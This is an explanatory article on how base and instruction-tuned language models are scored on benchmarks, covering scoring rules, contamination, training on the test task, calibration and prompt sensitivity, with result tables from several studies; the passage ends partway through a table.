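# Base and instruction-tuned language models on benchmarks: reliability gains and contamination

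## What base and instruction-tuned models are, and how a benchmark scores them

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a fragment of a word) in a text. Developers often release the same model in two versions. The base model is trained only to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The instruction-tuned model is the base model with further training on instructions and good responses to them, usually followed by training on human preferences or by reinforcement learning. Chat assistants are instruction-tuned models. Researchers test both versions on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and the instruction-tuned version usually scores higher.

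The tuned model could score higher for several reasons. It may have a better command of the subject, or it may only be better at putting its answer where the marking program looks for it. Its extra training data may also have contained the test questions or close practice for them. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how developers make the two versions and how a benchmark scores their answers.

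### From next-token prediction to following instructions

Pre-training, the first and longest stage, has a simple objective. Given the tokens x₁ to xₜ₋₁, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. Over a whole text, the quantity to maximise is

Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

The training text typically consists largely of web pages, along with textbooks, academic papers, code and synthetic material, according to *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025), a paper on testing base models. To generate text, a program picks a token from the model's distribution, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again.

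A base model continues whatever text it receives. The lecture slides *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* give an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. After the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", it continues with "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush" and moves on to John McCain of Arizona. The textbook that the slides accompany, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), pairs this with the output of Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI tuned from the same base model. Tülu answers the prompt as a question. Both models name the correct president, but the base model's output continues into a list of office-holders, so a scoring program has to identify where the answer ends.

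Instruction tuning keeps the next-token objective and changes the data. Each training example pairs an instruction with a response that fulfils it. The developer wraps the pair in a chat template, a set of special markers that show where the user's and assistant's turns begin. The sum in the objective above now runs over the response tokens alone, and the instruction serves as context. "Instruction tuning" here always means this supervised stage.

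Preference training often comes next. Each example contains an instruction and two responses, one that a judge preferred and one that the judge rejected, and training raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, each response receives a reward (for a maths problem, this may depend only on whether the final answer is right), and training makes high-reward responses more probable. Some developers apply reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without instruction tuning it first. Post-training refers to all training after pre-training.

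Chan and colleagues conclude from the difference in objectives that a base model's wrong answer need not be a failed attempt at a right one. Textbooks include mistakes on purpose to teach students to avoid them. In the pre-training corpus of one open model, they found one such mistake about supply and demand and another about Bayesian inference. A base model that follows "Answer:" with a wrong option, and then explains why that option is wrong, has produced plausible textbook text. Chan and colleagues show that this can happen, but they don't estimate how often it happens on ordinary benchmarks. Evaluators can partly address the problem by putting a few correctly solved examples before the question.

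### From a question to a score

An evaluator begins by writing the test question into a prompt, choosing details such as whether to start with "Question:" or "Q:" and whether to label an option "A." or "(A)". The prompt may also include a few solved examples, which makes it few-shot rather than zero-shot. MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 four-option questions in 57 subjects, comes with a fixed set of five examples per subject, and most evaluators use them. For a base model, the examples largely serve the purpose that an instruction serves for a tuned model, because they establish a pattern for it to continue.

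For an instruction-tuned model, the evaluator may also apply the chat template. According to the *Chat Templates* guide for the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used open-source testing program, the few-shot examples then become a mock conversation, with each question as a user turn and each answer as an assistant turn. The evaluator can add a general instruction at the top, or start the assistant's turn with words such as "The answer is:". The program also drops the space that it would otherwise insert before the answer. Spaces matter because most tokenisers assign one token to a letter at the start of a line and another to the same letter after a space, so a careless prompt can list the options with one token while the program scores the other.

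The program then has to determine the model's answer, and there are three common ways to do it. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing base models, includes a question from ARC, a benchmark of grade-school science: what is the Earth's core primarily composed of? The options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz, and iron is correct. The probabilities in the next three paragraphs are invented for illustration.

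Cloze scoring leaves the options out of the prompt. The program puts each one after "Answer:" and records its probability as a continuation. Suppose "iron" gets 0.12, "magma" gets 0.10, and the other two get far less. The program picks "iron" and the model gets the point. However, longer answers tend to have lower probabilities because they contain more tokens, so many evaluators divide the log-probability by the answer's length. Counting the leading space, "iron" has five characters and "magma" six, which gives −2.12/5 = −0.42 for "iron" and −2.30/6 = −0.38 for "magma". The program now picks "magma", and the model loses the point even though its probabilities haven't changed. Another correction divides the answer's probability after the question by its probability after the word "Answer:" alone, which helps when the right option is an unusual phrase. In practice, a sensible choice of rule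 seldom changes the results this much. Gu and colleagues found that, across 15 base models, using one fixed rule per benchmark gave scores within about a point of those from the best rule for each model.

A multiple-choice prompt lists the four options with their letters, and the program compares the probabilities of the letters after "Answer:". If A gets 0.10, B 0.28, C 0.20 and D 0.05, the model earns the point, because B (iron) is correct and has the highest probability of the four. It earns the point even if the word "The" has a probability of 0.30 and is what the model would actually have written, because the program compares only the four letters. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, an article from Hugging Face, the company that hosts many open models, gives a similar example in which the model's most probable next word is "Zygote" and it still earns the point.

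The third method scores text that the model generates, and it has the strictest requirements for the answer's format. The prompt can be the same as before. With the probabilities just given, the model begins with "The" and might produce "The core is mostly iron". An extraction rule that looks for a single capital letter finds no answer and gives this a zero, while a rule that also accepts the wording of an option gives it a one. A tuned model is more likely to write "B", or to write out its reasoning first (a chain of thought) and then "The answer is B", in which case the rule has to find the letter after the reasoning.

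Evaluators also mix these methods. Hugging Face found three programs in use for MMLU, one of which compared the probabilities of whole answers, including both the letter and the wording. LLaMA-65B scored 48.8% with that program and about 64% with the other two. Cloze scoring entered common use with GPT-3 because early models did badly when they had to pick a letter. But it doesn't work for options like "none of the above", and strong models score lower with it. Gu and colleagues therefore run both the cloze and multiple-choice versions and keep the better score.

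The last step is grading. For multiple-choice questions, the program checks the answer against a key, and for maths problems it usually compares the final number. For coding problems, it runs the model's code on a set of tests, and the usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The benchmark score is an average over items or, on MMLU, often an average over the 57 subjects.

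The choice of scoring method also depends on what the evaluator can access. If a chat service returns only text, the evaluator cannot compare probabilities, and the LM Evaluation Harness does not support probability-based tasks on such services. A published comparison may therefore score a base model on the probabilities it assigns to answer letters and a tuned model on its written answers, but report both results under the same benchmark name.

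### Splitting a score into form and substance

A small formula separates two things that a score mixes together. Let f be the share of items on which the model gives a usable answer, meaning one that the extraction rule can read. Let k be the chance that a usable answer is right, and g the score on the remaining items. Then

observed score = f·k + (1 − f)·g.

In an example with invented numbers, a base model and its tuned version are both right 80% of the time when their answers are usable (k = 0.80), and unreadable answers score zero (g = 0). The base model gives a usable answer on 60% of items and the tuned model on 98%. The base model therefore scores 0.60 × 0.80 = 48% and the tuned model 0.98 × 0.80 = 78.4%, a gain of about 30 points with no increase in knowledge.

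If the evaluator replaces each unreadable answer with a random guess among four options, g is 0.25, the two scores become 58% and 78.9%, and the gap shrinks to about 21 points. Few score tables report the number of unreadable answers, but an evaluator who counts them can also solve for k. With g = 0, a score of 48% and a usable share of 60% give k = 0.48/0.60 = 0.80.

The items on which a base model gives a readable answer may be the easier ones, in which case its k is inflated and the tuned model's k covers a harder set. When the program compares letter probabilities, every answer is usable, so trouble with the answer format lowers k instead. A weak base model may give "iron" a high probability in the cloze version and still do no better than chance at choosing between A, B, C and D. Gu and colleagues tracked one 7-billion-parameter model through its training and found that it began to pick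 up the lettered format only after about 400 billion tokens, well after its cloze scores had started to climb.

### Contamination and training on the test task

Contamination is the presence of test questions in the training data, either verbatim or reworded. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, gives a working definition for searches: a "sufficient presence" of a test sequence in a training sequence. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as sufficient, because the search has to distinguish text derived from the test item from text that resembles it by chance and from sources that the item's author used. If a question paraphrases an encyclopaedia article, for example, the article's appearance in the training data is not contamination. Auditors commonly look for n-gram overlap, a run of n consecutive words or tokens that appears in both the training text and the test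 item, so they have to decide how long the run must be to count.

Training on the test task differs from contamination. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) introduced the term in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* for practices that use knowledge of the test's form during training. For example, a model can get better at MMLU by training on other multiple-choice questions, without training on any MMLU questions. Their definition also covers a subtler practice, in which a developer tries several mixtures of pre-training data and keeps the one with the best benchmark results. Contamination is widely condemned, but they regard training on the test task as acceptable or at least unavoidable, a view open to dispute.

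In the formula, contamination raises k on leaked items but should have little effect on k for new ones. Practice on the task raises f and whatever part of k depends on handling the format, and these gains should carry over to new questions of the same type.

Older work sometimes calls both "contamination". *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), a comparison of 30 models by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), also counted a model as contaminated if it had been trained on data of the same kind as the test. HELM was meant to measure what models could do from a few examples, and its scores can't show that for a model already trained on thousands of similar ones, whatever its developers intended. HELM called the contamination strong when the exposure was extensive and weak when the model had seen only a marginal fraction of such data. It labelled T0++, an instruction-tuned model,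 "strong" on six benchmarks. It also applied the "weak" labels of GPT-3, a base model, to the tuned models that OpenAI derived from it. A leak in pre-training is present in both the base model and its tuned version, so it cannot explain the gap between their scores unless tuning makes the memorised answers easier to draw out.

### The blurred line between base and tuned models

Many recent base models have been trained on instruction data, although the description above assumes they have not. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues list Qwen (from the Chinese company Alibaba), Olmo 1.7 and MAP-Neo as families whose developers included instruction data in pre-training. The developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their pre-training text to look more like question answering. Much of this now happens in a separate phase called midtraining, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*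 (2025) defines as any phase between pre-training and post-training. The paper notes that midtraining data often include text in instruction format alongside code and mathematics. Developers generally still release the result as a base model.

Instruction data can also enter a base model's training data by accident, since the web now holds a lot of text written by chatbots. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that nobody can rule out that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral were trained on other models' outputs. It compares OpenAI's older davinci-002 to "pre-nuclear steel", which was made before atomic testing and is free of its fallout.

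Some base models already refuse harmful requests, though less often than their chat versions do. In the base versions of Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, many refusals read much like a chat assistant's. Chatbot text that leaked into their training data may explain some of this behaviour, but probably not all of it, because the first LLaMA model, whose web data predate ChatGPT, also refuses a fair share of such requests, in blunter language.

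The gap in benchmark scores between a base model and its tuned version therefore measures the effect of additional instruction data on a model that has already trained on an unknown amount of it. A small gap may mean that tuning does little for the task, or that the developer had already included much of the instruction data in the base model's training.

### Two senses of reliability

Claims that tuned models are more reliable can refer to either of two properties. One is stability, which means the score stays about the same when the evaluator rewords the prompt, reorders the options or changes the formatting. The opposite is prompt sensitivity, or how much answers or scores change when the prompt changes but its meaning does not. HELM's robustness metric tests stability by taking a model's worst result over several altered versions of each input, such as versions with typing errors. On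 one reading-comprehension benchmark, the 530-billion-parameter TNLG v2's score fell from 72.6% to 38.9% under this metric.

The other property is calibration, the match between the probability a model gives its answers and how often they are right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are correct. The usual summary, expected calibration error, groups answers by probability and averages the gap between probability and accuracy across the groups, so a perfect score is zero.

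High accuracy does not guarantee either property. Liang and colleagues found that more accurate models were worse calibrated on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, but better calibrated on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. On RAFT, a collection of text-classification tasks, most of the accurate models had a calibration error of around 0.2, but GPT-J, with an accuracy of at least 78%, had an error of 0.457.

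## Released pairs compared on the same benchmarks

The most direct way to measure the gap between a base model and its tuned version is to run both through the same testing program. The tuned version usually scores higher. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, makes this comparison for three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models.

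The table gives some of the results, in per cent. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options, GSM8K has grade-school maths word problems, and MBPP has short Python exercises. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

| Benchmark | 9B base | 9B tuned | 4B base | 4B tuned | 0.8B base | 0.8B tuned |
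|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 87.4 | 88.1 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 52.9 | 53.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 80.7 | 82.3 | 77.2 | 79.4 | 36.5 | 42.3 |
| BBH | 81.0 | 91.6 | 78.0 | 89.7 | 23.0 | 37.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.9 | 80.5 | 68.8 | 74.6 | 27.6 | 11.6 |
| GSM8K | 93.9 | 95.5 | 92.5 | 95.2 | 50.7 | 48.6 |
| MBPP | 89.2 | 80.2 | 85.2 | 77.2 | 15.8 | 32.8 |
| IFEval | 80.4 | 89.9 | 78.5 | 89.7 | 38.9 | 61.0 |

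The tuned version leads in 17 of the 21 comparisons, but by very different amounts. On MMLU the gain is below one point at every size. On BBH it is between 10 and 15 points, and on IFEval it reaches 22 points for the smallest model. The gains therefore came mainly from something other than the kind of factual knowledge that MMLU tests.

The 0.8B model's result on GPQA Diamond looks like a formatting failure. Its score fell from 27.6% to 11.6% after tuning, while random guessing would score about 25%. If its usable answers were correct at least 25% of the time, then at most 46% of its answers were usable (0.116/0.25). The rest probably never reached a letter. Small models trained heavily on long tasks tend to fall into repetitive loops, and the K2 team added a training stage to stop this in its own small models.

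The tuned 9B and 4B models score 9 and 8 points below their base versions on MBPP, and these losses are harder to explain. The models may have lost some coding skill or surrounded the code with text that the marking program couldn't run. Exposure to chat data is not enough to cause the drop, because K2-Horizon's own 7B model had seen such data by the end of midtraining and scored 91.0%.

These base models can also do much more than predict plain text. The 4B base model scores 76.5% on AIME 2026, a competition for strong American high-school students. The K2 team does not class the Qwen3.5 base models as trained on chat data, although earlier Qwen models were pre-trained partly on instruction data. Before any post-training, K2-Horizon's largest model improved from 70.7% to 84.9% on GPQA Diamond and from 81.3% to 92.5% on AIME between the first and last of its four midtraining stages. If the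 team had released the first-stage checkpoint as the base model, those improvements would have counted as gains from tuning.

Four pairs of small models in *Reasoning-preserved Efficient Distillation of Large Language Models via Activation-aware Initialization* (2026) show a similar contrast between MMLU and multi-step maths. Gemma3-4B's GSM8K score rose from 38% to 76% with tuning, while its MMLU score stayed at 58%. Minitron-4B gained only 6 points on GSM8K, and InternLM2-1.8B gained 11. Gemma3-1B's MMLU score rose from 24% to 39%, but 24% is chance level, so the base model's score may understate its knowledge because it had to answer by letter.

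The paper attributes Gemma3-4B's jump to the large amounts of maths and code that developers usually add to the tuning data, often with reinforcement learning as well. If so, part of the gain comes from training on the test task. This explanation fits one of the paper's experiments, in which tuning another small model on 200 million tokens of general conversation lowered its GSM8K score from 21% to 18%, although that model's reasoning was already impaired.

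Tuning also doesn't seem to help much when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), which tests what models know about real-world statistical distributions, compares six pairs, including Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. The tuned version did at least as well as the base version in every pair, but all the models did poorly.

Tuning sometimes makes up a large part of a model's total training. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes Logos, a 10-billion-parameter model that a single researcher built from scratch. Supervised tuning used 200 billion of its 1.02 trillion training tokens, almost a fifth, and reinforcement learning followed. The base model trails open models of similar size, but after tuning Logos ranks second of 30 models in maths, with 67.5% on AIME 2025.

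### GPT-4's exam scores before and after tuning

An older comparison, in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), found almost no gain from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI tested GPT-4's base model and its RLHF version on the multiple-choice questions from 28 exams and exam sections. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version 74.0%, and OpenAI concluded that post-training had not substantially changed the model's capability.

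The prompts probably explain part of this result. Each one contained solved problems from a similar exam, with explanations and answers. The published example has five art history problems, each ending with a sentence such as "The answer is therefore [C]". Because the prompts already showed the answer format, tuning had little room to raise the share of usable answers. OpenAI left the free-response questions out of the comparison because its method of sampling those answers probably favoured a model that can follow instructions.

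Although the averages are nearly equal, scores on individual exams show large differences in both directions. The tuned version scored higher on 13 of the 28 exams and lower on 15. It gained 13 points on AP Chemistry and lost 13 on AP Microeconomics. But many of the exams are short. The loss on the 30-question microeconomics section amounts to four answers, and the 12-point gain on AMC 12, a maths competition with 25 questions, amounts to three.

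OpenAI searched the pre-training data for the exam questions but not the reinforcement learning data, because that set was far smaller and it considered any particular question unlikely to appear there. It also mixed some of the training problems from GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems, into GPT-4's training data. The result may also not carry over to current models. GPT-4's reinforcement learning relied on human feedback, whereas K2's, for example, used programs that check whether the model has completed a task. This trains more directly for the skills that benchmarks measure.

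### Eight pairs on maths and medical calculations

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest evidence against the usual finding. It compares eight pairs of models, from Qwen3-0.6B to Kimi-K2, which has about a trillion parameters. It tests them on GSM8K (1,319 test problems), Math-500 (500 harder problems), Math-Perturb Hard (279 altered problems) and MedCalc, a set of medical calculations. All results use pass@20, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 20 answers is right.

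The next table shows the tuned model's score minus the base model's, in percentage points. The GSM8K columns compare a zero-shot prompt with one containing eight solved examples, both with chain of thought. The Math-500 columns compare two automatic graders, a standard one and Math Verify.

| Model | GSM8K, zero-shot | GSM8K, eight examples | Math-500, standard grader | Math-500, Math Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
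| Qwen3-0.6B | −1.7 | +2.6 | +3.0 | +5.2 |
| SmolLM-3B | −14.5 | −3.2 | +14.2 | +11.6 |
| Llama3-3B | +5.2 | +7.4 | +38.2 | +30.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | −29.7 | +3.1 | −12.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | −30.7 | +1.2 | −10.8 | −0.8 |
| Llama3-70B | −32.7 | −3.9 | +7.2 | +3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −26.7 | −1.3 | +5.4 | +3.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | −31.2 | −2.1 | +0.4 | −0.4 |

On zero-shot GSM8K, the base model leads in seven of the eight pairs. The gap is largest for Llama3-70B, where the base model scores 90.8% and the tuned model 58.2%. With eight examples in the prompt, those scores rise to 95.4% and 91.5%, and only the Llama3-3B pair is still more than four points apart, with the tuned model ahead. Munjal and colleagues take this to mean that tuned models rely on particular prompt patterns rather than on their own reasoning.

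The tuned models' zero-shot scores are probably a poor measure of their arithmetic, however. Tuned Kimi-K2 scores 67.6% on GSM8K's grade-school problems but 94.2% on the much harder Math-500. Tuned Qwen3-0.6B, with less than a thousandth of Kimi-K2's parameters, beats it on GSM8K by 17 points. Many of the larger models' answers were probably right but in a form the scorer could not read. If unreadable answers scored zero and the eight examples made all of Kimi-K2's answers readable, its score could rise from 67.6% to 95.8% with no change in its ability to solve the problems, provided that only about 71% of its zero-shot answers were readable (0.676/0.958).

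Munjal and colleagues also collected the two versions' answers differently. The tuned models had to write their reasoning and answer as fields in JSON, a structured data format, and a software library repaired malformed output. The base models could write freely, and a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, then extracted the first final answer it found. There was a good reason for this, since base models aren't trained to keep to an output format, but it meant that only the tuned models had to satisfy one.

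On Math-500, small models gain a lot from tuning. With the standard grader, Llama3-3B rises from 29.0% to 67.2% and SmolLM-3B from 72.0% to 86.2%. Larger models gain less consistently, and for the two mid-sized Qwen3 models the results depend on the grader. The Qwen3-14B base model beats its tuned version by 10.8 points with the standard grader but by only 0.8 with Math Verify. Switching to Math Verify raises the tuned model's score from 78.0% to 84.4% and lowers the base model's from 88.8% to 85.2%.

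A manual check of some answers found mistakes by both graders. Math Verify rejected a correct answer of one quarter because the model had used a slightly different typesetting command for the fraction. Both graders rejected a correct answer of "C" because the answer key had the letter in brackets inside a formatting command. Such errors may affect a base model and its tuned version unequally, because the two often write their answers differently.

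The choice of grader also matters on Math-Perturb Hard, whose problems resemble familiar ones but need a different solution. Tuned Qwen3-14B scores 38 points lower than on Math-500 under the standard grader and 16 points lower under Math Verify. The other three tuned models in this comparison drop by 12 to 38 points across the two graders. Munjal and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign that tuned models generalise poorly, but the drops can be attributed to tuning only if the base versions drop less. The two tests also don't contain matched problems, so some of the drop may reflect harder questions.

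### Twenty different attempts and twenty similar ones

Varied answers tend to raise a model's pass@20 score, and the two versions produced their 20 answers in different ways. For the base models, Munjal and colleagues used chain-of-thought decoding, which takes the most probable first tokens and continues the answer from each one separately. The answers therefore begin differently and often follow different lines of reasoning.

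For the tuned models, they drew 20 ordinary samples at a temperature of 0.05. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature T, the program raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 0.05 the power is 20, so if two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the program will pick the second only about three times in 10,000. Most of the 20 answers will therefore be nearly identical.

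The effect on pass@20 can be very large. Take a model that has a 10% chance of solving a given problem in one attempt. The chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.10)²⁰ = 88%.

If all 20 attempts are copies of the first, the chance stays at 10%. A base model's attempts are not fully independent, so its advantage would be smaller than if they were, but it effectively gets close to 20 separate attempts, while the tuned model gets little more than one.

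This difference in sampling helps explain why base models score so high on zero-shot GSM8K, but not why the tuned models score so low, since the tuned models reach 81% or more with eight examples and the same kind of sampling. It also makes the Math-500 gains of the small tuned models more convincing, because they beat their base versions even though the sampling put them at a disadvantage.

Other research does not suggest that base models generally win at 20 attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) uses pass@k to measure the limits of what a model can solve, and finds that base models already produce correct answers to hard problems within 128 or 1,024 attempts. It also notes that random tokens would produce a right answer if k were large enough. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compares models before and after reinforcement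 learning at up to 16 attempts. The trained versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B kept a clear lead throughout, while the lead of the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B shrank with more attempts.

The result can also depend on the task and the size of the model. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), the pass@k curves of a 7B model and its base version cross on AIME problems, but those of a 32B pair never do. On a logic puzzle that is probably rarer in pre-training data, reinforcement learning let models of both sizes solve more problems. The paper advises caution with pass@k because the metric is sensitive to sampling settings. In Munjal and colleagues' study, those settings differed between the two sides of every comparison.

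### The MedCalc results

MedCalc questions ask for results such as a dosage, a date or a risk score. Munjal and colleagues tried a direct prompt, a prompt that adds "Let's think step-by-step", and a prompt with one solved example. The base models' scores under the direct and step-by-step prompts are identical to two decimals in every category, so the table lists them once. All figures are overall pass@20 scores in per cent.

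| Model | Base, no example | Tuned, direct | Tuned, step by step | Base, one example | Tuned, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 42.69 | 25.98 | 30.37 | 52.05 | 57.02 |
| SmolLM-3B | 61.89 | 36.96 | 39.26 | 44.79 | 43.74 |
| Llama3-3B | 62.08 | 16.14 | 28.94 | 46.42 | 34.57 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.05 | 55.49 | 56.83 | 72.40 | 67.81 |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.11 | 60.17 | 60.17 | 79.08 | 76.22 |
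| Llama3-70B | 51.67 | 21.78 | 44.89 | 61.60 | 42.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 62.99 | 40.88 | 65.81 | 78.99 | 74.79 |
| Kimi-K2 | 76.22 | 38.01 | 70.11 | 89.40 | 74.79 |

The base model leads in most comparisons. Munjal and colleagues conclude that base models already have most of the knowledge that MedCalc requires and that tuned models depend more on the prompt. Kimi-K2's rise from 38% to 70% shows that tuned models do depend on the prompt. But the identical base scores aren't evidence that base models depend on it less, because they look like a single run entered twice.

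Several rows in the version of 19 January 2026 also look like mistakes. Without a solved example, the SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B base models have identical scores in six of the seven categories and differ by less than a point in the other, which is very unlikely to happen by chance with two unrelated models. The 3B Llama model also scores 10 points above the 70B one in this setting. Both small models lose about 16 or 17 points when given a solved example, while the other six base models improve.

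Another row of scores appears twice among the Qwen3 models. The 8B base model with no example and the 0.6B base model with one example have the same overall score and the same scores in all seven categories, so at least one of the two rows must be wrong.

If these rows stand in the latest version, the MedCalc comparisons for the four smallest pairs are weak evidence. Excluding them removes the tuned models' worst deficit, 46 points for Llama3-3B under the direct prompt, and three of their four wins. Tuned Qwen3-8B has two of those wins, with the direct and step-by-step prompts, and tuned Qwen3-0.6B has the third, with one example. All three are against the row that appears twice. In the four largest pairs, the base model still leads by 3 to 19 points with one example. When the tuned model gets the step-by-step prompt, the base model leads by 6 to 10 points in three pairs and trails by 3 in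 DeepSeek-V3.1.

The way the models generated their 20 answers may explain some of what remains. Many clinical scores are small whole numbers, so 20 varied attempts can cover most of the plausible answers, but are much less likely to hit an exact date by luck. The category scores fit this explanation. The Qwen3-0.6B base model gets 93% on diagnosis questions and 5% on dates. The Llama3-70B base model gets 83% and 5%, while its tuned version, with the step-by-step prompt, gets 67% and 35%.

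Some of the base models' lead when the prompt includes a solved example could still be real. *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (Irsoy, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) points to a possible trade-off between learning from examples in the prompt and following instructions. Llama3-70B is consistent with this, since the example raises the base model's score by 10 points but leaves the tuned model slightly below its own step-by-step score. Running both versions with the same sampling method and answer parser would be a better test.

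### What differs within a pair

Even with identical sampling and grading, comparing a released pair would not show which part of the tuning changed the score, because the tuned version has usually gone through several stages of post-training, each with its own data. Evaluators often change the prompt as well, and the chat template alone can change the score. Any of these could explain Qwen3.5's drop on MBPP.

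Intermediate versions would help separate the training stages, but the K2 team notes that developers rarely release them. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, uses seven model families with a published base version, a version after supervised tuning and a later "aligned" version. The last stage is direct preference optimisation, a form of preference training, in four families, and reinforcement learning in DeepSeekMath and others. In the SmolLM2 family, the supervised version is listed as trained from a different base checkpoint than the one the study tested.

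A single checkpoint can also be unrepresentative. At one checkpoint during the midtraining of K2-Horizon's 3.7B model, the MMLU-Pro score fell by about 28 points and the GSM8K score by about 15, with no matching jump in training loss. Both scores had recovered by the next evaluation. Developers probably wouldn't release a model during such a large drop, but smaller swings could easily be mistaken for an effect of tuning.

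Results for base models are also weak evidence about their tuned versions. Chan and colleagues argue that a reasoning bias in a base model may disappear once training rewards correct answers, and that researchers who test base models have to rule out poor instruction following as the cause of a failure. Outside researchers usually can't compare the base and tuned versions of the most capable models, because leading laboratories rarely release the base versions. OpenAI could run its exam comparison only because it had GPT-4's base model in house.

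## Tests that change the prompt or the way the answer is read

A single prompt gives little evidence of how steady a model is, so researchers keep the questions fixed and change the wording or layout around them. Their results for base and tuned models conflict. Released tuned models usually react less than their base versions to small layout changes, but some base models became more sensitive when researchers applied only ordinary supervised tuning. Tuning usually worsens calibration, the other sense of reliability.

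### How researchers measure prompt sensitivity

The simplest measure of prompt sensitivity is the spread, the gap between a model's highest and lowest scores when the benchmark is run in several equivalent formats. Sadrieh (2026), in the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, cites two large examples. Sclar and colleagues found spreads of up to 76 accuracy points between formats that differed only in details such as separators, capital letters and spacing. Cao and colleagues found a spread of about 45 points for Llama-2-70B-chat, a tuned model that scored 9.4% with its worst prompt.

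The spread misses changes that cancel out. Suppose a model answers only the first 50 of 100 questions correctly in one format and only the other 50 in another. Both scores are 50%, so the spread is zero, even though the result on every question has changed. Sadrieh estimated how much variation the spread misses by comparing the gap between the best and worst prompt templates on a whole dataset with the same gap on individual examples. Across four models and 11 datasets, a fixed ranking of templates left an average of 54% of the variation unexplained. On HellaSwag the figure was 15%, because a few templates did badly on nearly every example.

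Output consistency, the share of questions on which the model gives the same answer in every format, avoids this problem. However, it does not measure how close the model came to changing its answer.

POSIX, a prompt sensitivity index from 2024, is calculated from the probabilities a model assigns to responses. For each pair of equivalent prompts, the evaluator takes the model's response to one and calculates how much the log-probability of that response changes under the other. The index divides the size of the change by the response's length in tokens and averages over all pairs. If a ten-token response has a log-probability of −5 under the prompt that produced it and −8 under a reworded one, the pair contributes 0.3.

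Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, introduced a measure that looks below the level of the answer. It starts from the log-odds of the correct answer,

v = log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the probability of the correct option's letter. The researchers replace some of the words in the question and options with a masking token, record v, and repeat this for every combination of masked words. They can then calculate how much a group of words contributes only when all of its words are present. For two words, this "interaction" is

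I(green, hand) = v(both) − v(green only) − v(hand only) + v(neither).

In their example, "He is a green hand", the words "green" and "hand" together mean "beginner", which neither word means alone. The calculation for larger groups uses the same pattern of alternating signs, and the interactions add up exactly to the model's log-odds.

The sensitivity score compares the interactions under two templates. The researchers rescale the interactions by their size and keep those that are large under at least one template. If an interaction has strength a under the first template and b under the second, its score is

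|a − b| / ((|a| + |b|) / 2).

The final measure averages this over interactions, pairs of templates and questions. It runs from 0, when nothing changes, to 2, when every interaction disappears or reverses sign. One of the paper's examples is the question "Which one of these animals does NOT lay eggs?" When the template changed, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" fell from 0.624 to 0.608, which would score about 0.03. The interaction between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.518 to −0.059, which scores the maximum of 2.

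Qin and colleagues found that most of the large interactions were unstable even when the model's answer stayed the same. Models with higher sensitivity scores also tended to give less consistent answers, so the measure tracks visible behaviour to some extent. An evaluator who cares only about the benchmark score could still reasonably ignore instability that doesn't change the answer.

### Fifteen released pairs with five layouts

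Qin and colleagues applied their measure to 50 open models from six families, using questions from ARC and MMLU. Each question appeared in five templates with the same content. The differences were as small as "ANSWERS:" for "Answers:", a double colon for a single one, or "A)" for "A." The sample includes 15 base models and their tuned versions, and the table gives their sensitivity scores. Lower scores mean a steadier model.

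| Model | Base | Tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.716 | 1.691 | −0.025 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.628 | 1.541 | −0.087 |
| Llama-2-70B | 1.507 | 1.433 | −0.074 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.655 | 1.473 | −0.182 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 1.752 | 1.631 | −0.121 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.695 | 1.631 | −0.064 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 1.687 | 1.665 | −0.022 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.578 | 1.368 | −0.210 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.575 | 1.484 | −0.091 |
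| Qwen3-8B | 1.555 | 1.499 | −0.056 |
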